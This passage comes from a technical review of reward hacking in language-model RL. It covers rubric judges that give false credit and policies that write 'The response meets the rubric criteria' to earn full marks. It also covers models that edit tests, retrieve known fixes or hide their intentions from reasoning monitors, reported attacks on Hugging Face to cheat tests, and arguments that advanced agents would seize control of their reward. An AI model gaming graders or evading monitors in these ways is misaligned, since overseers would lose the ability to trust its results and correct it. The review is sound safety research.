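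| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost when the criteria were added into one score. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but recovered almost nothing, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Weighting the important criteria more heavily didn't help either.

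The all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem essential. Partial credit within groups worked about as well, and so did having the judge read the original checklist and give one score from 1 to 10. In all these variants, no criterion earns points on its own. The single overall score is the simplest, but in science it recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. Putting all the criteria into one all-or-nothing group produced tied scores in about two thirds of the GRPO groups, which may be why coverage was lower.

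Even ProRubric ended 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. Credit still adds up across groups, and ProRubric's responses averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Judges without a rubric disagreed about whether training had improved the responses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33% of clear decisions, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80%.

On this medical task, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, worked better than training against the rubric's score. The researchers used existing answers as examples, each the best of six by rubric score. The resulting model scored 66.3 on appropriateness and slightly exceeded ProRubric on HealthBench (35.1 against 34.7). But on a set of hard science questions, it fell from 41.1% to 36.0%, while ProRubric rose to 43.9%.

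### Credit for content that isn't there

The discussion so far assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct. Mahmoud and colleagues tested what happens when the training judge is too lenient. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with two different judges and had a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, grade the same responses against the same rubrics. They did not use the panel's grades in training.

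Their main measure is the exploitation rate. Every 25 steps, they look at the criteria that the training judge now credits but didn't credit at the previous checkpoint. Let $N$ be 1 for each of these newly credited criteria and $J$ be 1 if all three panel members reject the credit. Then

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

where $w$ is the weight of the criterion and the sums run over all test prompts and criteria. If the judge newly credits 40 criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects 26 of them, the rate is 65%.

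| Training judge | Field | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On the untrained model's medical answers, only 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts gave credit that the panel's majority would have refused. By the end of training, nearly two thirds of the new credit was false. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise. A judge's overall error rate on ordinary responses is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform once a policy trains against it.

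The rate can rise without any new exploitation. If a judge grades some criteria inconsistently, a few will look newly credited at every checkpoint even if the policy hasn't changed, and these make up a larger share of the newly credited criteria once real improvement slows. HealthBench scores are better evidence of harm. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the medical policy peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, it was still improving at the end of training and reached 0.316.

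Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe each of 53,447 false credits and sorted the descriptions into three types:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the judge inferred something that the response never stated, or overlooked a missing reason or qualification.
- In 29.4%, the response mentioned the right topic or a related idea but not the specific point.

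The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. The first type could be a problem for all-or-nothing groups, because each group turns many simple criteria into one with several parts. A judge that passes a group after finding only half of what it requires would undo the benefit of grouping.

Some judges often give credit to responses that lack the content a criterion requires. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and removed the passage that met it, leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When they removed only the generic statements, GPT-4o-mini gave credit in 93.1% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 95.0%. For GPT-4o-mini, removing the required content reduced credit by only 11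 percentage points more than removing the generic statements.

### What a strict judge can't fix

The stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem for Mahmoud and colleagues. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

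Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics leave out. They classified nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the total weight goes to criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% to criteria that reward being correct or avoiding something undesirable. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should contain, but they can't list every way an answer can be misleading, padded or beside the point. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

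*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes this explanation, since changing only how the criteria combine recovered part of the loss. But this recovered less than two fifths of it, even with failure clauses, which themselves add some of the missing penalties. The two explanations are compatible, because a summed score rewards adding material and a rubric with few penalties deducts little for it.

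Running a panel of frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They sampled ten responses from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned them with and without the rubric. The smaller the difference, the more the policy already writes as if the rubric were in its prompt. Across four runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak training judge's score kept rising to the end, so it was no use for deciding when to stop.

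### Full marks for the whole group

A rubric score also has a ceiling, and policies do reach it. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen3-8B model trained on medical rubrics averaged 98.0% on its training prompts late in training. On a harder set of health conversations, a stronger judge gave it 28.2%, and the training judge scored the same responses about 40 points higher.

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) counted how often such scores leave a group without a signal. They compared two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning on rubrics. In one, the model learns to reproduce answers written by a stronger model that can see the rubric. In the other, on-policy distillation, it writes its own response and learns to match the stronger model's probabilities for each next token. They then trained both models by reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-32B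 as the judge. After 600 steps on science questions, the model that had first learned to reproduce answers earned full credit on all eight responses in 41.2% of groups. Rewards within those groups could differ only through other parts of the reward, such as the length penalty.

Much of that full credit was undeserved. The policy had learned to describe its answer as complete without completing it. On one physics problem, it wrote that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that "The response meets the rubric criteria", and it earned 1.000. A response from the distilled model with actual formulas earned 0.648. Wang and colleagues flagged the 75% of responses that contained such claims and had the same judge regrade them, requiring quotations as evidence. The run's average score dropped from 0.830 to 0.404, while the distilled model's dropped only from 0.894 to 0.889.

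The policy may have learned this habit from the copied answers, because the stronger model had instructions to maximise its rubric score. But when Wang and colleagues removed that instruction in another run, the policy used a different exploit. It wrote outlines in which it told the reader to "discuss" or "provide" the content, and regrading lowered its score from 0.677 to 0.362.

### Errors among the best responses

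Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward's accuracy matters most among the best responses. They assume that true quality under the reference model is uniform between 0 and 1, and that the proxy reward has the same distribution but may rank responses wrongly. Let $q(t)$ be the true quality of a response with proxy reward $t$, and let $h(t)$ be the density of proxy rewards under the optimal KL-penalised policy. The average true quality of that policy's responses is then

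$$\int_0^1 q(t)\,h(t)\,dt, \qquad h(t) = \frac{e^{t/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

Under their assumptions, this average is also the probability of beating a random response from the reference model. The factor $e^{t/\beta}$ gives most of the weight to high proxy rewards. At $\beta = 0.1$, 63% of the optimal policy's responses come from the top tenth of the proxy's ranking and fewer than 1% from the bottom half. The table applies the formula to a reward that ranks all responses correctly, one that reverses the order of the worst half, and one that reverses the order of the best half.

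| $\beta$ | KL (nats) | Win rate, correct ranking | Win rate, worst half reversed | Win rate, best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 99% | 99% | 51% |

Scoring errors among the worst responses hardly matter once the policy has moved away from them. If the judge misscores the best responses, quality follows the familiar pattern of rising and then falling, and the damage early in training is so small that a developer would probably not notice it.

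A ceiling, where the best responses tie at full marks, does less harm than a reversal, where a worse response outscores a better one. Ties at the top stop progress but don't push the policy towards worse answers. If the rubric gives full marks to the entire best half and ranks the rest correctly, the win rate levels off at 75% as $\beta$ falls, because the policy draws evenly from the tied responses. In the run that began with copied answers, the judge produced reversals as well as ties, sometimes scoring empty claims above real derivations.

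### What the remedies achieved

The next table lists the tested remedies, with all scores out of 100. The studies used different models and judges, so the gains aren't directly comparable. Most of them also used HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that this kind of score rose while appropriateness fell, so a gain on it doesn't rule out worse answers.

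| Remedy | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped criteria (ProRubric) | Appropriateness | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| Stronger training judge | HealthBench, best checkpoint | 29.3 | 31.6 |
| Rubric Dropout, medicine | HealthBench-Hard, late in training | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Rubric Dropout, science | ResearchQA, late in training | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| MetaRubric | HealthBench-Hard, accuracy only | 7.2 | 10.3 |
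| Criteria refined on strong responses | HealthBench | 30.0 | 35.1 |

Rubric Dropout removes a random 30 to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. All responses to a prompt lose the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then earns credit only when that criterion is kept. Suppose one response leads its group by 6 points on a single criterion with weight 6, and another leads by 6 points across six criteria with weight 1 each. With half the criteria removed at random, both lead by 3 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 3 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, so broad improvements give a steadier signal. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

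Dropout slowed the decline but hardly raised the peak. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. The best medical checkpoints scored 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with it. A developer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from dropout, much as with PAR, but it adds almost no computation because it needs no extra calls to the judge.

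Rubrics often state the same requirement more than once, which weakens the method. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, at least one survives 87.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria together lowers this to 50%, and in the experiments it further improved the stronger judge's scores. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differ most lowered those scores. The medical score fell to 27.0, below the score from training with no remedy.

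MetaRubric changes both the judging and the rubric. For each criterion, the judge gives three scores between 0 and 1, for whether the response satisfies the criterion, contains the required content and supports that content with evidence. Only the lowest of the three scores is used. A small language model also answers questions about the case using only the response, to check whether the response contains the facts. Between stages of training, MetaRubric rewords unclear criteria and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails.

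Fan and Yoon report gains over ordinary GRPO in all 21 comparisons, though much of the gain may not come from rubrics. On HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3-4B scored 10.6 with GRPO, 13.0 with MetaRubric, and 13.3 with Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by the group's spread. At 8 billion parameters, Dr. GRPO scored 9.7 and MetaRubric scored 10.3. Each configuration was run only once, so differences this small are weak evidence.

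The evidence checks didn't help by themselves. When Fan and Yoon kept the checks but froze the rubric's wording and weights, the 4-billion-parameter model fell to 9.9, slightly below ordinary GRPO. Training a new model on the final version of the rubric raised its score only from 8.8 to 9.0. Fan and Yoon suggest that the sequence of revisions matters because each revision addresses the errors the policy is making at the time. Each result comes from a single run, so the differences could also be due to chance.

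Zhang and colleagues instead add criteria that separate good responses from better ones. They collect answers from strong models, score them with the current rubric and give the top two to GPT-4.1, which adds or revises criteria based on the differences between them. In one medical case, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Only one answer met it. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on different versions of the rubrics. Win rates are percentages against Qwen3-8B, a stronger model of the same size.

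| Rubric | Health, win rate | HealthBench score | Finance, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7 | 30.0 | 37.2 |
| Refined on one pair of good answers | 22.4 | 29.1 | 39.1 |
| Refined on one pair of stronger answers | 26.5 | 31.6 | 42.2 |
| Refined on four pairs of stronger answers | 31.4 | 33.5 | 48.9 |
| Same, with answers from varied models | 34.4 | 35.1 | 49.6 |

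The quality of the example answers mattered, as the theory predicts, and in longer runs the most refined rubrics also delayed the decline. But the best rubric, which was refined on varied answers, agreed with GPT-4.1 on only 47.9% of pairs of strong responses, up from 40.3% for the original rubric. These figures count every tie as an error, so the rubric may have tied responses more often than it misranked them. Another version had slightly higher agreement (49.2%) but trained a worse policy, so agreement on strong responses is only a rough guide to how well a rubric trains a policy.

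The win rates are biased towards the method because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners. Zhang and colleagues also kept the weighted sum, and many of the added criteria, like the one about imaging, reward a response for including one more thing. The researchers didn't measure whether the main advice remained easy to find.

In all of these studies, the evidence of exploitation depends on other language models, which may share the training judge's blind spots. CHERRL, a test environment from Yang and colleagues, avoids this dependence by planting known biases in the judge and detecting when the policy begins to exploit them. It only diagnoses reward hacking, so the table lists no gain for it, but experimenters could use it to test the remedies against known flaws.

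## Pass/fail rewards and the limits of a ceiling

Under a pass/fail reward, no exploit can earn more than an ordinary correct answer, but language models still cheat on tests. The average reward is the probability of passing, so training favours anything that raises that probability, including cheating.

At the KL-penalised optimum with a small $\beta$, failures almost disappear, and the passing responses keep their relative proportions from the reference model because they all earn the same reward. If the reference model solves a problem honestly in a share $h$ of its attempts and passes by cheating in a share $e$, cheating accounts for about $e/(h+e)$ of the optimal policy's responses.

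| Honest passes before training | Passes by cheating before training | Share of cheating at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 83% |
| 0% | 0.5% | 100% |

The ceiling helps on easy problems, because cheating earns no more than honest work and stays rare. It helps less on hard problems, where few honest attempts pass. Consistent with this, Kunvar Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark found that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may start to do so on harder variants (cited in Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)).

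Real training can be less favourable than the optimum. GRPO strongly reinforces a lone pass in a group, whether or not it was honest. One trick may also work on many problems, and training then reinforces it on all of them, while the policy has to find most honest solutions separately.

### Cheating that spread beyond the tests

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They tested how a model that had learned to cheat in coding environments used in Anthropic's production training behaved elsewhere. According to Rogero, learning to cheat drastically increased deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research. RLHF then removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only chats would have missed what remained.

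A countermeasure called inoculation prompting worked better. During training, researchers tell the model in the prompt that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The usual explanation is that a model that cheats is then following instructions, so training doesn't reinforce disobedience along with the exploit. But Rogero notes that researchers poorly understand why the method works and have found gaps in it. The method also leaves the exploit in place, and MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend it as one layer of defence among several.

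*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Misalignment rose as runs began to reward hack, but not in runs that never learned to hack. With inoculation prompts, models that hacked scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that never did. The researchers also tried to instil the same idea before reinforcement learning by training a model on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model professed this belief far more often than the base model, even in debates and under adversarial prompting, but the training did not protect it against misalignment.

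Developers can also try to stop the cheating by having a second model search the policy's written reasoning for signs of an exploit. But Rogero warns that when developers make this second model's verdict part of the reward, models can learn to hide their intentions and keep cheating. Penalising specific patterns of activity also reduces hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit for *Investigating reward hacking*, but had more trouble than expected getting models to hack through reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one problem to another. In their fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily. Results from one family of models may therefore not hold for another.

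### How often current models cheat

Cheating can make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run with the same tools. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed.

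| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. The Decoder points out that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Discarding the runs with cheating also left no data for several informative long tasks. METR concluded from other evidence that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also cautioned that cheating rates can depend on how the prompts and tasks are worded. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

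Some evaluations measure cheating directly by setting impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates of hacking:

| Task | Model | No warning (%) | Told not to hack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0 | 37.5 |
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5 | 20.0 |
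| Impossible computer tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0 | 31.6 |
| Impossible computer tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3 | 3.8 |

The newer model hacked less in all four comparisons. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, where most tasks have an honest solution. Warnings reduced hacking in three of the four cases, but Opus 4.6 hacked more often on computer tasks when told not to. METR found a similar result in 2025. In a test that Rogero reproduces, a model hacked in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when told to use only the methods the designer likely intended.

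Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes an automated review of about 1.5 million training episodes. The review found some cases in which the model edited or deleted tests to pass, and some in which it tried to satisfy inferred grading criteria instead of doing the task. It found no clear evidence of unexpected coherent goals.

Models also cheat when they could have succeeded honestly. A ceiling doesn't discourage this, because cheating still gets the same reward as an honest pass. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own coding model, had an agent audit runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. When Cursor blocked access to the code's history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If both figures describe the same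 problems, the model had retrieved fixes for about 55% of them but lost only 14 points without that option, so it could probably have solved around three quarters of the problems it cheated on.

It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. The studies Rogero reviews reach different conclusions, and some find opposite trends for different developers' models. But the most serious attempts to cheat have become more elaborate. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the model repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. Anthropic also had security incidents with its own models, and it acknowledges that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

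### Why reaching the target isn't enough

One might expect an agent with a modest goal to stop once it has reached it. Economists and philosophers call such an agent a satisficer, because it accepts an outcome that is good enough, whereas a maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility. Armstrong (2011) argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that this modesty may not last. For any utility function $U$,

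$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a maximiser acts}] \ge \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a satisficer acts}]$$

Unlike a maximiser, a satisficer doesn't always make the decision that is best in expectation. If it can modify itself, becoming a maximiser may therefore be the easiest way to meet its target. It could also build a maximiser to do the work.

The inequality shows only that becoming a maximiser would work, not that a satisficer would choose it, since a satisficer that already expects to meet its target has no reason to change. One of Armstrong's readers offered a case where it does have a reason. Sally wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. She gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her 9, or 10 if she turns down the 9. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10 and expect 9. She could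 also meet the target by choosing her whole strategy in advance, but then she would behave like a maximiser in this game.

Much of the disagreement comes from where the cap is applied. An agent can cap the expected number of paperclips, $\min(\mathbb{E}[U], 9)$, or the number counted in each outcome, $\mathbb{E}[\min(U, 9)]$. A $10^{-100}$ chance of making $10^{101}$ paperclips has an expected yield of 10, so it fully satisfies the first agent but is worth almost nothing to the second. Kwa and colleagues make the same distinction when they require a reward ceiling to apply to each response. The second agent avoids the gamble, but Armstrong points out that it is still a maximiser, with a bounded utility function.

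A pass/fail reward belongs to the second kind. Let $V$ be 1 if the outcome is good enough and 0 otherwise. Then $\mathbb{E}[V]$ is the probability of a good enough outcome, so an agent that maximises it always prefers a 99.9% chance to a 99% chance. Armstrong gives the example of an agent that has made enough paperclips but keeps counting them obsessively to be sure.

The ceiling makes the remaining gains small. Raising the probability of passing from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the expected reward, which at $\beta = 0.05$ offsets the penalty on only 0.18 nats of KL divergence. If effort or drift is penalized, an agent may well stop at 99%. But it stops because of the penalty, which works only if it covers the means the agent would use to go further.

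### Influencing the grader

An agent can make a pass more certain by taking control of whatever records it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to do this. They consider an agent that has to learn its goal from its observations. A large reward might mean that the world is in a state its designers like, or the reward signal might itself be the goal. While the grader works as intended, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so the agent can't tell from ordinary experience which is correct.

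The agent can find out which reading is right by interfering with the reward once. Suppose honest work earns 0.9 on average, and the agent gives the second reading a probability of only 1%. Successful interference would earn 1 under that reading and 0 under the intended one. The expected loss from the test is $0.99 \times 0.9 = 0.891$. If the second reading is right, the agent gains 0.1 in the test and in every later episode, an expected gain of 0.001 per episode. The test is therefore worth running if the agent expects more than 891 episodes. If the interference works, the reward that arrives is 1, which contradicts the intended reading. No observation can refute the second reading, because it defines the reward as whatever signal arrives.

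The argument needs several assumptions:

- The agent plans ahead and is good enough at forming hypotheses to consider both readings.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the intended reading.
- Testing the two readings costs little compared with what it might gain.
- Some course of action open to the agent really would give it control over the reward.
- The agent can carry out that action even if people try to prevent it.

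Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that the fourth assumption fails for systems that can take only a few restricted actions, but that internet access lets a system take many complex ones. The fifth assumption rests on the idea that an advanced agent would probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win. Cohen and colleagues conclude from such assumptions, according to the University of Oxford, that the agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy. A ceiling on the reward would not prevent this, because the agent could always use more resources to make it slightly more certain that it will keep receiving the maximum.

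The main objection is that a trained model may not pursue reward, a question also discussed in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A policy may have learned habits that earned reward without having any concept of reward, in which case it has no reason to seize control of the signal. Rogero cites an experiment in which researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research fine-tuned o3 on statements about what users, developers and the grader preferred, then observed what it did when these preferences conflicted. It strongly favoured the grader's preferences, and did so more as training progressed. This somewhat weakens the objection, but following a grader's preferences is very different from taking control of the grader.

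Another reply is to redesign the agent. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, proposes that an agent judge its plans by its current reward function. If the agent could rewrite that function to give full marks for doing nothing, the current function would still give no marks for doing nothing, so the agent would gain nothing from the change. This removes the incentive to change the reward function, but it doesn't help if the function is already flawed. A program that cheats to pass faulty tests still gets full marks from the current function.

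### Limiting the optimisation itself

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers limit how hard an agent optimises instead of how much it can earn. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution $\gamma$ over actions, for instance how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. If $S$ is the set of top actions, with total probability $q$ under $\gamma$, the quantilizer chooses an action $a$ with probability

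$$Q(a) = \frac{\gamma(a)}{q} \;\text{ if } a \in S, \qquad Q(a) = 0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm an action causes. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{a \in S}\gamma(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_{a}\gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]$$

The inequality holds because the second sum includes more actions and none of them has negative harm. Expected harm can therefore grow by a factor of at most $1/q$. The proof uses nothing else about $c$, so designers don't need to know in advance what the harm might be. If scores have no ties, the guarantee and its price look like this:

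| $q$ | Average percentile of chosen action | Largest growth in expected harm | KL from $\gamma$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 | 2 times | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 10 times | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 times | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 1,000 times | 6.9 |

Taylor shows that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility. Best-of-10 sampling, for example, also multiplies the probability of any response by at most 10, but the response it chooses is on average only at the 91st percentile. A developer could approximate a quantilizer, with the same limit of 10, by sampling 100 responses and choosing at random among the ten highest-scoring ones.

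Quantilization protects against two problems that a KL penalty or a modest target does not prevent. In the heavy-tailed example from Kwa and colleagues, a KL divergence of 0.00003 nats was enough to make extreme responses $10^{15}$ times as probable. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ can't make any response more than 100 times as probable. The same limit applies to Armstrong's worry: if one in a million actions under $\gamma$ hands the task to a maximiser, this quantilizer would choose such an action with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

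The guarantee also limits success, because the proof works for any nonnegative quantity. If a pass has probability $s$ under $\gamma$, the quantilizer passes with probability at most $s/q$. The model that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained on Fortran initially solved 0.09% of the problems, so a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ could have solved at most 0.9%. Across training, 6.64% of the model's programs were correct. Matching that rate would require a $q$ of about 0.014, which would allow up to 74 times as much harm as under $\gamma$.

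With a pass/fail reward, the optimal policy for a very small $\beta$ is a quantilizer with $q$ equal to the reference model's pass rate, so the limit on harm is weaker for harder problems. On the problem where the reference model passes honestly 0.1% of the time and cheats 0.5% of the time, the optimal policy cheats 83% of the time. A quantilizer with $q$ fixed at 0.1 would cheat 5% of the time, solve the problem honestly 1% of the time and fail the other 94%.

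Quantilization's guarantee is useful only if $\gamma$ is trustworthy. Claude Mythos Preview hacked in 20% of its attempts at impossible coding problems even when told not to. If those hacks passed the tests, they would fill the top tenth of its responses, and a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ and this model as $\gamma$ would always hack. The hacking rate would rise fivefold, from 20% to 100%, which is well within the tenfold increase the guarantee allows. Cohen and colleagues also list quantilization among the approaches that concern them.

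Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The limit on harm also weakens when an agent makes a series of choices. Quantilizing each step with $q = 0.1$ can make a harmful ten-step plan up to $10^{10}$ times as probable. Quantilizing over whole plans with the same $q$ limits the increase to a factor of 10, but the developer has to generate and score many complete plans to choose one.
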